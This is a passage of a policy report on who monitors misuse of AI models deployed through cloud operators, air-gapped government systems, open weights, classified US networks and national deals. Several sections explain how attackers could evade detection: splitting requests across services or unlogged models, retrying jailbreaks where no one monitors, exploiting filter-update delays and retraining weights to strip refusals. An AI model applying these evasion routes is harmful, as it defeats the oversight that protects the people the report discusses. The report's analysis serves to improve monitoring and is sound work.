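| Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff | AWS | No prompts or responses |
| Fable on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Presumably Anthropic | Prompts and responses |
| Fable on Google Cloud | Google | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Fable on Microsoft Foundry | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft staff | Microsoft | No prompts or responses |

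Google probably does the monitoring on its own service, since it runs the detection there for customers who hold their own logs. A Foundry customer would need to ask who does it before signing. Otherwise, a bank that wants to keep its prompts from Anthropic's staff could choose a familiar cloud company and then find that Anthropic holds the log.

The last column is uncertain even for Bedrock. AWS promises not to share prompts and responses. It could still send Anthropic an alert, a monthly count or a description of a new attack, but its rules don't require it to.

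### What the operator gains and loses

Some of the developer's safeguards come with the model. Fable 5.1 on Bedrock has classifiers that block certain cybersecurity and life-science requests as they arrive, and moving the log to AWS doesn't affect this blocking. AWS warns customers to expect many more refusals than with earlier Claude models.

After a refusal, the customer can retry the same request on an older model, such as Opus 4.8, sometimes at a discount. AWS retains nothing from Opus 4.8, so AWS's log would contain the refused request but not the older model's answer. Opus 4.8 is less capable, which limits the harm, but an investigator would still want to know what it wrote.

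The operator can also see things that a developer can't. Bedrock offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. Suppose an attacker uses a GPT model to research a target and Claude to write the malware. If the attacker bought access directly from each developer, each would see only half of the work. On Bedrock, both halves come from one AWS account. AWS also has the customer's billing details. It may also rent the customer the servers used in the attack, in which case unusual network traffic could confirm a suspicion raised by a prompt.

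But AWS currently loses much of this advantage because of its retention rules. It keeps all traffic from Fable, only flagged traffic from GPT models, and none from Opus 4.8. An attacker who knows this could move the most revealing steps to an unlogged model without leaving Bedrock. Like OpenAI on its own API, AWS may also be unable to tell apart the users of a customer's app.

AWS is also less likely than Anthropic to know what a new attack on Claude looks like. Anthropic learned the methods of the espionage group GTG-20006 by investigating the group's use of Claude. It can share this knowledge with AWS as internet addresses, descriptions or updated classifiers, without receiving any customer prompts. Sharing information in the other direction is harder. When an attack first appears on Bedrock, an AWS reviewer has to recognise that the technique is new, then describe it well enough for Anthropic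 to build a defence without seeing the original prompts.

The transfer weakens detection most when an attacker uses more than one service. In the earlier probability example, thirty linked requests gave a 66% chance that the user was an attacker. If the attacker sends fifteen through Bedrock and fifteen through Anthropic's own API, neither company's estimate rises above about 0.4%. Under the June rule, Anthropic could have combined the two halves. Now it would need AWS to share information about the Bedrock requests, and AWS would have no particular reason to do so with an estimate that low.

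A similar split can happen inside AWS. With global routing, AWS may process one customer's requests in several regions and store part of the log in each. AWS doesn't specify in its rules whether the monitor compares these parts. If the monitor doesn't compare them, it could miss a pattern of misuse even when the attacker uses a single account and doesn't try to avoid detection.

The transfer still benefits a government because a local operator can investigate and suspend a customer without sending any prompts abroad, and local authorities know whom to approach. That depends on keeping the log and the reviewers in the country, which Bedrock's global routing for Fable 5.1 doesn't guarantee.

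### How well do operators detect misuse?

There seems to be no public data on how often cloud operators catch people misusing a developer's model. Even the basic statement in AWS's rules is only that Bedrock "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms". The rules don't include a detection rate, the number of conversations reviewed or the number of customers suspended.

Amazon employs people who understand how to attack these models, since its researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June. But those researchers knew they were running an attack, while a reviewer of live traffic has to pick out a similar attempt among a huge number of ordinary requests.

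Developers' own detection rates are unknown too, so a poor result for AWS wouldn't by itself show that the transfer had made detection worse. A direct comparison would be more useful. With AWS's agreement, Anthropic could run the same simulated attacks through its own API and through Bedrock, without warning either group of reviewers, and count how many each group caught.

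## Deployments cut off from the developer

Azure Government is Microsoft's separate cloud for American public agencies and their contractors. It offers OpenAI's models, but with less monitoring than Microsoft's commercial cloud. Microsoft tells customers that it hasn't enabled every abuse-monitoring feature there, and that they must take "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and mitigate prohibited use. Content filters are on by default, and customers must apply to change them.

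Microsoft doesn't identify the missing features. It must still classify content, because the filters depend on that. But it says that none of the service's features enabled in Azure Government store customer data at rest, so Azure Government probably lacks the store of prompts that Microsoft's reviewers use elsewhere. By April 2026, Microsoft had added newer models, including GPT-5.1, but hadn't changed this wording.

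Only the agency can detect misuse spread over many requests, unless Microsoft has kept some other way of comparing them over time. To do so, the agency has to log the prompts, score them and pay someone to read the results. Microsoft doesn't define "reasonable" measures, so an agency could decide that much less is enough.

Microsoft still runs the machines in Azure Government and could presumably switch on more monitoring. Nobody outside can do that for a disconnected deployment.

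### Closed models on disconnected machines

Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped runs Google's cloud software, including its Gemini models, on machines with no link to the internet. Google advertises it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. The US Defense Department has authorised the air-gapped services for Impact Level 6, which covers classified data, according to Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

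Google keeps a role even when the network link is cut. Its terms for the product let customers use Gemini only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". Customers send prompts through an API and may not download any part of the model. Google, or somebody acting for it, therefore operates the system, even though the system can't send data back to Google.

The terms don't require these operators to look for misuse and contain no clause about logging prompts. On its connected cloud, by contrast, Google may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days in the customer's chosen region.

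Google's general prohibited-use policy still applies to the disconnected machines. Google can suspend the AI service immediately if it suspects a customer of reverse-engineering a model, using its output to build a similar one or aiming the service at children. It can also cut off a customer that fails to keep the models secure. Most of these grounds protect Google's own technology. A customer who used Gemini to plan a cyberattack would break the prohibited-use policy, but Google would learn of it only if someone at the site told them.

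Customers can switch off or modify some safety filters, where the service allows it. They are then solely responsible for what the model produces.

Microsoft's disconnected system lets organisations keep "governance and policy control" without a cloud connection, according to Phillips. Such tools can help an administrator control who uses the machines and trace a suspicious account, but they don't replace a classifier that can assess users' requests to the model. Mistral and Cohere also let customers run models on their own hardware, where the vendor receives prompts only if the customer sends them.

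### Open-weight models run by a state

A state that uses an open-weight model doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It can download the weights, or hire a contractor to do so, and run the model on its own GPUs. The developer has no account to suspend and may never learn that the state is using the model.

The state can also change the model. An engineer with the weights and a modest set of examples can retrain it to stop refusing certain requests, and can leave out any separate safety filter that the developer publishes.

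The boundary between open and closed deployments isn't always clear. Google lets customers upload other developers' models to its air-gapped system, but disclaims all liability for them. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. Two of them, NVIDIA and Reflection, work on open-weight models, though the announcement doesn't specify which models the military will run.

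Open weights let a conscientious state monitor misuse more thoroughly than the buyer of a closed model can, though nobody can make a state do so. Anthropic's linear probe, described earlier, detects dangerous requests from the numbers a model produces internally. A state with the weights can build its own probe, combine it with a complete log of prompts and adjust both whenever it likes. A customer using Gemini through Google's API can't build such a probe because it has no access to the model's internals.

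### Which safeguards keep working

| Safeguard | Closed model on a disconnected site | Open-weight model run by a state | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work | Work until someone retrains the model | Attackers find more ways around them |
| Bundled filters | Work while switched on | Work if the operator installs them | Attackers find more ways around them |
| Classifier updates | Stop unless someone brings them in | Depend on the operator | Each missed update leaves a larger gap |
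| Account bans | Only people at the site can impose them | Only the operator can impose them | The developer's knowledge of attackers doesn't arrive |
| Licence terms | Bind the customer | Vary, and may not restrict use | Remain in force, but breaches stay hidden |
| Withdrawal of the model | Needs people at the site to delete it | Practically impossible | Gets harder as users come to depend on the model |

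Trained refusals survive best when a deployment is cut off from the developer, because they are part of the weights. They can also obstruct a government's legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

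Governments have a reason to ask for fewer refusals before the model arrives. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a Pentagon contract document that requested "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft and that the final contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Under either account, the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse.

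A model's trained refusals work the same way on a disconnected machine, but if nobody monitors that machine, an attacker can keep trying to get around them. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker whose account is closed after 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63%. Account bans therefore make trained refusals more effective, but a disconnected site gets that benefit only if someone there monitors use.

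Bundled filters also keep running without a connection, but the developer can't fix them against new attacks until the customer installs an update. Suppose someone publishes a way around a filter and the developer needs ten days to write a fix. On a connected service, the developer can install the fix the day it is ready. Google gives customers who operate its air-gapped software themselves 30 days to install each release. If that rule applied to the filter, the bypass could work for 40 days instead of ten. It would work indefinitely on a site that never installs updates.

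The developer also can't easily tell whether a filter is still on. Remote attestation could prove that the approved version is running, but someone would have to carry the proof out of the site.

Old models can have old safeguards, but a separate government cloud doesn't always keep models longer than the commercial cloud does. Microsoft scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo to retire from Azure Government in February 2026, three months after it retired from the commercial cloud. But it scheduled an early version of GPT-4o to retire from Azure Government six months earlier than from the commercial cloud.

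A ministry that runs a model on a disconnected system can easily ban an account, because it knows its own officials. But it doesn't know what the developer has learned about attackers elsewhere. If Anthropic discovers that a hacking group reuses a particular prompt, the ministry won't know to search for it unless Anthropic tells the ministry and someone loads the information onto the system.

Licence terms still apply, but they prevent misuse only if the customer obeys them. Tillipman argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a vendor can maintain after deployment. A contractor that disagrees with the government usually has to seek a remedy afterwards. The developer may have no contract with the people using the model, because the military can buy it as part of another company's product. Permissive open-weight licences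 such as Apache 2.0 are weaker still, since they don't restrict how the model is used.

Withdrawing a disconnected model requires people at the site to cooperate. Google's terms require customers to stop using its models and delete them when the service ends. Because Google operates the Gemini service, its operators may be able to delete the models themselves. A developer that has handed over a copy can demand deletion but may have no way to confirm it.

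Even a willing customer can take a long time to remove a model. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026. By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, according to Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change (quoted in Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A customer that wants to keep the model might not remove it at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

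### The test case of classified American networks

It is hard for a developer to stay involved when its model runs on classified networks, because the government controls every connection and every person with access. The dispute that led to the February order made some of the arrangements public. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed agreements with its competitors.

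The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. According to undisputed facts set out by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor couldn't block requests or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit". It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which the policy for commercial customers restricted.

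Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A lack of clearance can't explain why it had so little access, because the company held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. In at least one important case, Anthropic didn't know whether its tools had been used. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether the military had used them in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

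OpenAI's arrangement appears to be quite different. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company describes these terms:

- The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI doesn't put them on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone.
- OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, which it runs itself, and can update the classifiers.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.
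- OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it.

OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. If the terms work as described, a classified system can include both classifiers run by the developer and people who understand them. The cloud requirement matters because the developer would find it much harder to maintain a safeguard on thousands of separate devices.

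The Intercept obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February that independently supports part of this. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so the public has only OpenAI's description of what its classifiers can access or block.

Google seems to have accepted less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "can't veto usage". The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it received, but this is weak evidence that none exists because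 it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models | Google's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards while the model runs | A monitor that scores prompts but can't block them | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | Settings that Google adjusts at the government's request |
| What the developer can see | No direct view of use, and no access to the scores | Enough to check its limits, according to OpenAI | Not public |
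| Developer's cleared staff | The company had clearance, but no direct view of use | Engineers and safety researchers | Not public |
| Source of the information | Undisputed facts in court | OpenAI's statement and a partly redacted contract | Press reports |

### How much control a government will accept

If OpenAI's account is accurate, a developer can stay involved in a closed environment. Claude Gov and OpenAI's models both served classified users, but under very different terms. Secrecy makes the developer's involvement more expensive, since the company needs cleared staff and approved ways to install updates. The larger obstacle is probably the government's reluctance to let a supplier interfere.

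The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, yet OpenAI controls safeguards that could block a lawful request. Tillipman notes that OpenAI's published terms don't make clear which would prevail. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safeguards would then depend on OpenAI's bargaining position, which could weaken if a competitor offered an equally good model with fewer restrictions.

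The courts have disagreed about how dangerous a developer's influence is. In August, the federal court in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the company had no access to its models after deployment. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

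The two rulings concern different laws and address different fears. A developer without remote access can't switch off a deployed model, but it has already trained the model's refusals and could train different ones into the next version. The appeals court's reasoning therefore applies to these trained refusals, the safeguard that works best without a connection. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

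A government that worries about sudden refusals can still accept some developer-run safeguards. It could test each new classifier on sample tasks before installing it, as it can already test Anthropic's models before deployment. It could also let a classifier raise an alert without blocking the request, so that the classifier could not shut the model down in the middle of an operation. Claude Gov's monitor worked roughly this way, except that the scores never reached Anthropic. Giving the scores to a cleared Anthropic employee inside the network would have let someone who knows the model look for misuse, without letting the company stop an operation.

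As with customer-held logs, the hard case is when the customer is the one misusing the model. If a minister orders an agency to surveil political opponents, the agency's monitors work for the person giving the order. A developer's employee might recognise the violation, but the contract and secrecy laws would limit what they could tell anyone outside.

Secrecy also limits what other customers can learn from an attack. A researcher with a security clearance who discovers a new jailbreak on a classified network may be unable to describe it to the colleagues who maintain the public classifiers. An alert containing only a category and a severity, like the one OpenAI receives from customer-held logs, would reveal much less. But even the fact that a military unit triggered a biological-weapons alert could be secret, so the government would have to approve each kind of signal before it left the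 network.

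## What national deployment offers say about monitoring

Few governments can bargain with a developer as the Pentagon did, so most choose from packages that developers have designed. One of the most ambitious is OpenAI for Countries, which began as a plan to build data centres abroad and now also covers schools, health services and training for civil servants. OpenAI has published a fair amount about how it will protect the models it supplies to governments, but much less about who will monitor them for misuse.

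### What OpenAI offers governments

OpenAI launched the programme in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its project with Oracle and SoftBank to build very large data centres. OpenAI offered to help countries build their own data centres, adapt ChatGPT for their citizens and set up national start-up funds. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI hoped for ten projects in the first phase.

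The offer included security and safety controls, among them the physical security needed to "deploy, operate and protect" the models. OpenAI didn't mention looking for misuse. It listed preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" as a principle of democratic AI, but didn't explain how it would notice a partner doing so.

In January 2026, OpenAI extended the programme to education, health, skills training, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-up support. The partnerships now have little in common. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is getting a giant data centre. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid consumer subscription. On 17 November, Chile became the latest country to join (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Its science ministry signed a non-binding memorandum that contains no commitment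 to invest or buy anything.

The schools branch has the most members. Developments Today's *OpenAI is making schools a government-scale AI market* lists Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the UAE, Jordan, Singapore and CRUI, the association of Italian university rectors.

The product behind a national agreement helps show who monitors the deployment, because OpenAI's rules on storage and review depend on the product. Maltese citizens get a consumer subscription, Estonian students get ChatGPT Edu, and Abu Dhabi's government uses OpenAI's regional processing. For ChatGPT Business, a plan for company teams, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs in the United States whatever storage region the customer picks. If the customer picks a region outside the United States, OpenAI also stores a copy of every prompt and response in the United States for a limited time. A public agency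 that bought this plan for its local storage could easily overlook the data kept in the United States.

OpenAI says these practices don't describe ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, so readers can't use them to infer what a national agreement leaves unstated. But the description of these practices shows that a company can explain in two sentences where monitored text goes and why. OpenAI's announcements for Germany and the UAE include no comparable explanation.

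### Guarding the model and monitoring its users

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a short paper on the programme's security. It makes three main commitments:

- OpenAI will protect its models with encryption, security built into the hardware, and defences against physical attacks, dishonest insiders and tampering in the supply chain.
- It will keep watch over everyone who can reach its models and internal systems, and nobody will get that access unless OpenAI itself approves it.
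- It will evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model. Some models may be too dangerous for certain places under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model could cause severe harm.

In the paper, OpenAI promises "monitoring" of people with access to its systems, and it plans to use its own models to help. The paper includes no such promise about the people who send prompts.

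Securing a model is a different job from monitoring it for misuse. It means stopping people from copying the model's weights. A thief who gets the weights can run the model anywhere, without OpenAI's involvement, and remove its refusals. The threat comes from technicians, administrators and hackers who can reach the machines. Warning signs include an unexpected login, a disk leaving the building or a large file moving across the network.

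Misuse monitoring concerns people who are allowed to use the model. Suppose OpenAI perfectly protects a model in a foreign data centre against theft, and an official with a valid login asks it for convincing emails that will trick journalists into revealing their passwords. The defences against theft wouldn't detect this, because the official doesn't touch the weights or enter the data centre. A classifier that reads prompts might detect it, but wouldn't stop a technician from walking out with the disk that holds the weights.

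The two jobs partly overlap. Strict control over who can enter OpenAI's systems should also keep the host country's technicians from reading prompts stored there. Illicit distillation, as in the Alibaba case, copies a model's abilities without taking its weights, so the developer has to examine usage to catch it. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to keep access to some usage data, even in a country whose government would prefer it had none.

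The pre-deployment review comes closest to addressing misuse. If OpenAI can't monitor a site, it can decline to send its most dangerous models there. This could prevent more harm than a good monitor would, but the review takes place before anyone has used the model, so it can't detect later misuse, such as someone logging in with an official's stolen credentials. OpenAI offers only a few, mostly older, models for processing in the UAE, but it hasn't said these reviews are the reason. A shortage of suitable computers could explain it just as well.

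Governments and developers agree much more easily on protecting model weights than on monitoring. OpenAI wants to protect the weights because they are its most valuable property, and the American government wants to keep them from rivals. OpenAI says it consults American export-control officials about its foreign partnerships. A host government has little reason to object to guards and encryption, but it may object strongly to an American company examining what the host's officials write.

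### What a country may change

*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out how far OpenAI will adapt a model to a country. The limits are based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it intends its models to behave. Some rules, which OpenAI calls red lines, apply to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also won't allow anyone to use them for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

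Further rules apply when OpenAI offers a product such as ChatGPT directly to consumers. Localisation may change the language or tone, but not the facts or the balance between them. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must show the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

Telling users when the law required an omission gives them a small part in enforcement. A student who sees such a notice can complain or look for the information elsewhere. Someone using software that a ministry built on OpenAI's models may get no notice, because OpenAI commits to showing them only in its own consumer products.

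The red lines have no such limit, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy how it would detect a breach. Training the model to refuse is one way to enforce them, and it works well when a single prompt reveals the purpose, but with mass surveillance a single prompt often wouldn't. Suppose 40 officials each ask a model to summarise the public posts of 250 people a day. Together they cover 10,000 people, but each request is an ordinary summary. A welfare office might process as many case files, so volume alone wouldn't show that this was surveillance either. OpenAI would need to compare the requests and know something about who was sending them.

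That conflicts with another red line, protecting people's privacy when they use AI. A monitor that reads everything could detect more government surveillance, but it would also expose more citizens' conversations to OpenAI. Using only software to monitor customer-held logs is an attempt to avoid this conflict. OpenAI's localisation policy, published months before that system existed, doesn't mention it.

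### OpenAI for Germany

In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP, the German business software company, announced OpenAI for Germany, a service meant for employees of governments, administrations and research institutions (OpenAI, 2025). They would use it for tasks such as managing records, and the partners plan to add AI agents that work inside existing office systems.

OpenAI supplies the AI technology. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, supports the service with its German cloud, which runs on Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP plans to expand Delos Cloud's infrastructure to 4,000 GPUs for AI.

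The companies promised to meet strict data sovereignty, security and legal standards. They didn't explain who would operate the model, who could read prompts or who would enforce OpenAI's usage rules. On its ordinary cloud, Microsoft screens prompts sent to OpenAI's models, and its employees may read flagged ones. If Delos runs the German service, its staff could take over that work. Microsoft could also continue it under German supervision, or the service could rely on real-time filters without any later review. The announcement is compatible with all three arrangements, though they would protect customers very differently.

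The difference would matter most for the planned agents. An agent that sorts thousands of records might send hundreds of requests for every one an official types. If it began copying tax files that the official had no work reason to see, each request might still look like normal office work. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare the requests with the official's job. A German operator could probably do this better than OpenAI, if it kept a log and was allowed to read it.

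The partners planned to launch in 2026, but a launch remains unconfirmed. Ernicke's *Deutschland-Ausbau* reported in August that OpenAI was still trying to get its own data centres in Germany, separately from Delos Cloud. If OpenAI later served German agencies from its own data centre, it would presumably receive prompts directly, and it would be simpler to determine who monitors them.

### The United Arab Emirates

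The UAE was the first country to join. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, built with Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42. G42 is to build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE*.

Reports differ on whether any of the cluster is running yet. The National (2025) reported that the head of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign investor, told a conference in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. In August, tbreak wrote that the site was starting to come online in phases. But *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, stated that the first 200 megawatts were still due to start up during 2026 and that G42 said work on the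 campus was on track.

The UAE's public commitments mostly concern the technology. In return for American chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. The war with Iran has also made physical protection more urgent. Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March, and Iran later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials are now considering air defences, underground buildings and a network of sites instead of one campus.

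OpenAI's local service doesn't depend on the whole project being finished. Since August, eligible customers have been able to run a model on GPUs in the country. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu the residency guarantee covers conversations, uploaded files and backups. Keeping backups in the country satisfies a residency rule, but an attack on the country's data centres could destroy both the records and their backups, including any that an investigator needed.

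*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Abu Dhabi's government already uses the local service. The government converts its regulations into a form that AI can read, and the model then helps officials check applications for permits and certificates. The first pilot covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision.

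This record helps officials check the model's work. If an importer's document contained a hidden instruction to approve a shipment, an official might notice that no regulation supported the approval. But the record wouldn't necessarily reveal that an official had used the same system to write malware, because that request has nothing to do with a permit.

OpenAI runs the model, so its classifiers could still block such a request on arrival. The next steps would depend on the product. If the government built the pilot on OpenAI's API, the restricted monitoring terms for the Emirati region would apply, and an investigation would depend on what records the government had kept. OpenAI could suspend the government's account, but that would stop the food-import checks as well as the malware requests.

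Many Emirati users may soon reach OpenAI's models through another company. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, has signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools, and will build products with OpenAI. If Inception42 sells those products through its own account, it may know which ministry or employee sent a prompt when OpenAI doesn't. It might then be well placed to investigate a criminal who had stolen a ministry's login. But Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, so Inception42 might be much less well placed to report surveillance by the state.

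OpenAI argues in its principles for national security partnerships that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "regimes unaccountable to their populations", should decide how governments use AI. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies. Those principles may not apply to the pilot, because checking food permits is not national security work. But the agreement that brings OpenAI's models to schools also covers government in general, and the red line against mass surveillance applies to everything the agreement covers.

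### Estonia

The Estonian project is the simplest of the three. By February 2026, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. It is part of ChatGPT Edu, the product for schools and universities. OpenAI mentions no local cloud company or government operator in its description, so it presumably runs the model as it does for other Edu customers.

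OpenAI also sets the rules, and its red lines apply in full. Its localisation policy doesn't cover who may read a student's prompts or how OpenAI looks for misuse. The general terms for ChatGPT Edu may cover both, so the omission isn't evidence that nobody monitors the service.

OpenAI says its schools programme includes large, government-led research partnerships. Researchers might study whether students learn more when ChatGPT gives hints instead of answers. Looking for students who use it to threaten classmates is a separate task, done by different people reading different conversations. A research agreement wouldn't by itself permit or require anyone to do it.

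Localisation also makes detection harder, because a classifier has to recognise threats in Estonian, including those written in teenagers' newest slang. A monitor that worked well in English could miss them. Teachers would understand the slang, but they can only help if someone shows them the conversation or a student reports it.

### Offers from other developers

Abu Dhabi's government has agreements with several suppliers, so it is also useful for comparing them. In March 2025 it signed a multi-year deal for a sovereign cloud with Microsoft and Core42, another G42 company, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2025), which runs the emirate's digital services. The government has since made Microsoft 365 Copilot its standard AI tool for office work. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) says all of Copilot's AI processing takes place inside the UAE.

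The main non-American supplier is Inception, which also belongs to G42. In February 2026, it agreed to develop AI with the Department of Government Enablement (2026) for the government's internal work, starting with procurement and staffing. If the system uses an Emirati model, no foreign developer needs to receive the prompts. That would remove the risk of an American company reading them, but it would also remove the chance of an outsider noticing misuse by the state.

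When the department uses several AI companies, one official's work can be split across their systems. A dishonest official could use Inception's software to find a supplier's weaknesses, Copilot to draft a misleading contract and OpenAI's permit system to get the goods through. Each company would see only part of the scheme. The department may be the only organisation that could connect the parts, because it takes part in all of these projects, but it would have to keep logs from each service and assign someone to compare them.

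European alternatives don't automatically come with monitoring either. A German ministry could avoid American suppliers by running a Mistral model on its own hardware, but it would then have to do its own monitoring. Gerke's *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* reports that Germany withdrew from a project with Mistral and SAP and dropped the planned framework contract.

Google's terms for its disconnected system are more explicit about who operates the model, but they don't require those operators to look for misuse.

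The table below compares these offers with Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US government agencies. A contract or a separate policy may well cover the points marked "Not established".

| Offer | Who runs the model | Who can read prompts | Who enforces usage rules | Status | Published duty to detect misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Germany | Not established; Delos provides the cloud | Not established | Not established | Planned for 2026; launch unconfirmed | None in the announcement |
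| OpenAI in the UAE (permit pilot) | OpenAI | Depends on the product; on the API, normally only the customer after the model answers | OpenAI; API customers must also ensure compliance | Live | No explicit duty to search; API customers answer for their users |
| ChatGPT Edu in Estonia | OpenAI, presumably | Not established | OpenAI | Pilot under way in February 2026 | None in the localisation policy |
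| Microsoft Copilot in Abu Dhabi | Microsoft, presumably | Not established | Not established | Rollout announced | Not established |
| Inception in Abu Dhabi | Not established | Not established | Not established | Announced in February 2026 | Not established |
| Google's disconnected Gemini | Google or its contractor | Nobody at Google through a remote connection | Google, which depends on reports from the site | In use | None in the product terms |
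| OpenAI's models on Azure Government | Microsoft | The agency, from any logs it keeps; Microsoft's access not established | Microsoft and the agency | Live | Yes, on the agency |

### Assigned duties and missing ones

Azure Government is the only offer in the table with an express duty to detect misuse, and Microsoft assigns that duty to the customer. The duty is vague, but if someone used the service for a cyberattack and nobody had examined the prompts, it would be clear that examining them had been the customer's responsibility.

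OpenAI's API terms are less direct. A customer on the restricted monitoring terms must make sure its users follow the rules, which will often require some checking. But the customer could try to do this by training staff and limiting who gets a login, without searching for misuse. If an official still broke the rules, the customer would be responsible for the breach, but it wouldn't necessarily have broken a promise to search.

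In the German case, the public can't tell whether the companies have assigned the monitoring work. A press release about a service that hasn't opened rarely covers incident reports or suspended accounts, but a detailed contract may. The partners are large and careful companies, but that isn't enough reason to assume the contract has a clause assigning the work. The German government could settle the question by publishing the clause with sensitive technical details removed. Attackers would gain little from learning, for example, that Delos reviews alerts.

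Chile is at an earlier stage. Its memorandum leaves the details for later, including what each side will provide, so there may be no service to monitor yet. OpenAI says the partnership has the support of an export programme run by the US Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A joint Chilean and OpenAI team still has to agree on goals and a first work plan. If the plan includes a tool for civil servants, the team could decide, before anyone gets a login, who will keep the logs, who may read them and who must act on an alert.

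## Whether host governments take over the duty

Local law could assign someone to look for misuse if a national agreement doesn't. But the main AI laws now in force mostly require companies to report serious harm once they know about it. They don't require anyone to search a ministry's prompts, and the EU and South Korean laws exclude defence and national security.

### Duties to report, and what triggers them

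| Rules | Who has the duty | What triggers a report | Must anyone read prompts? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
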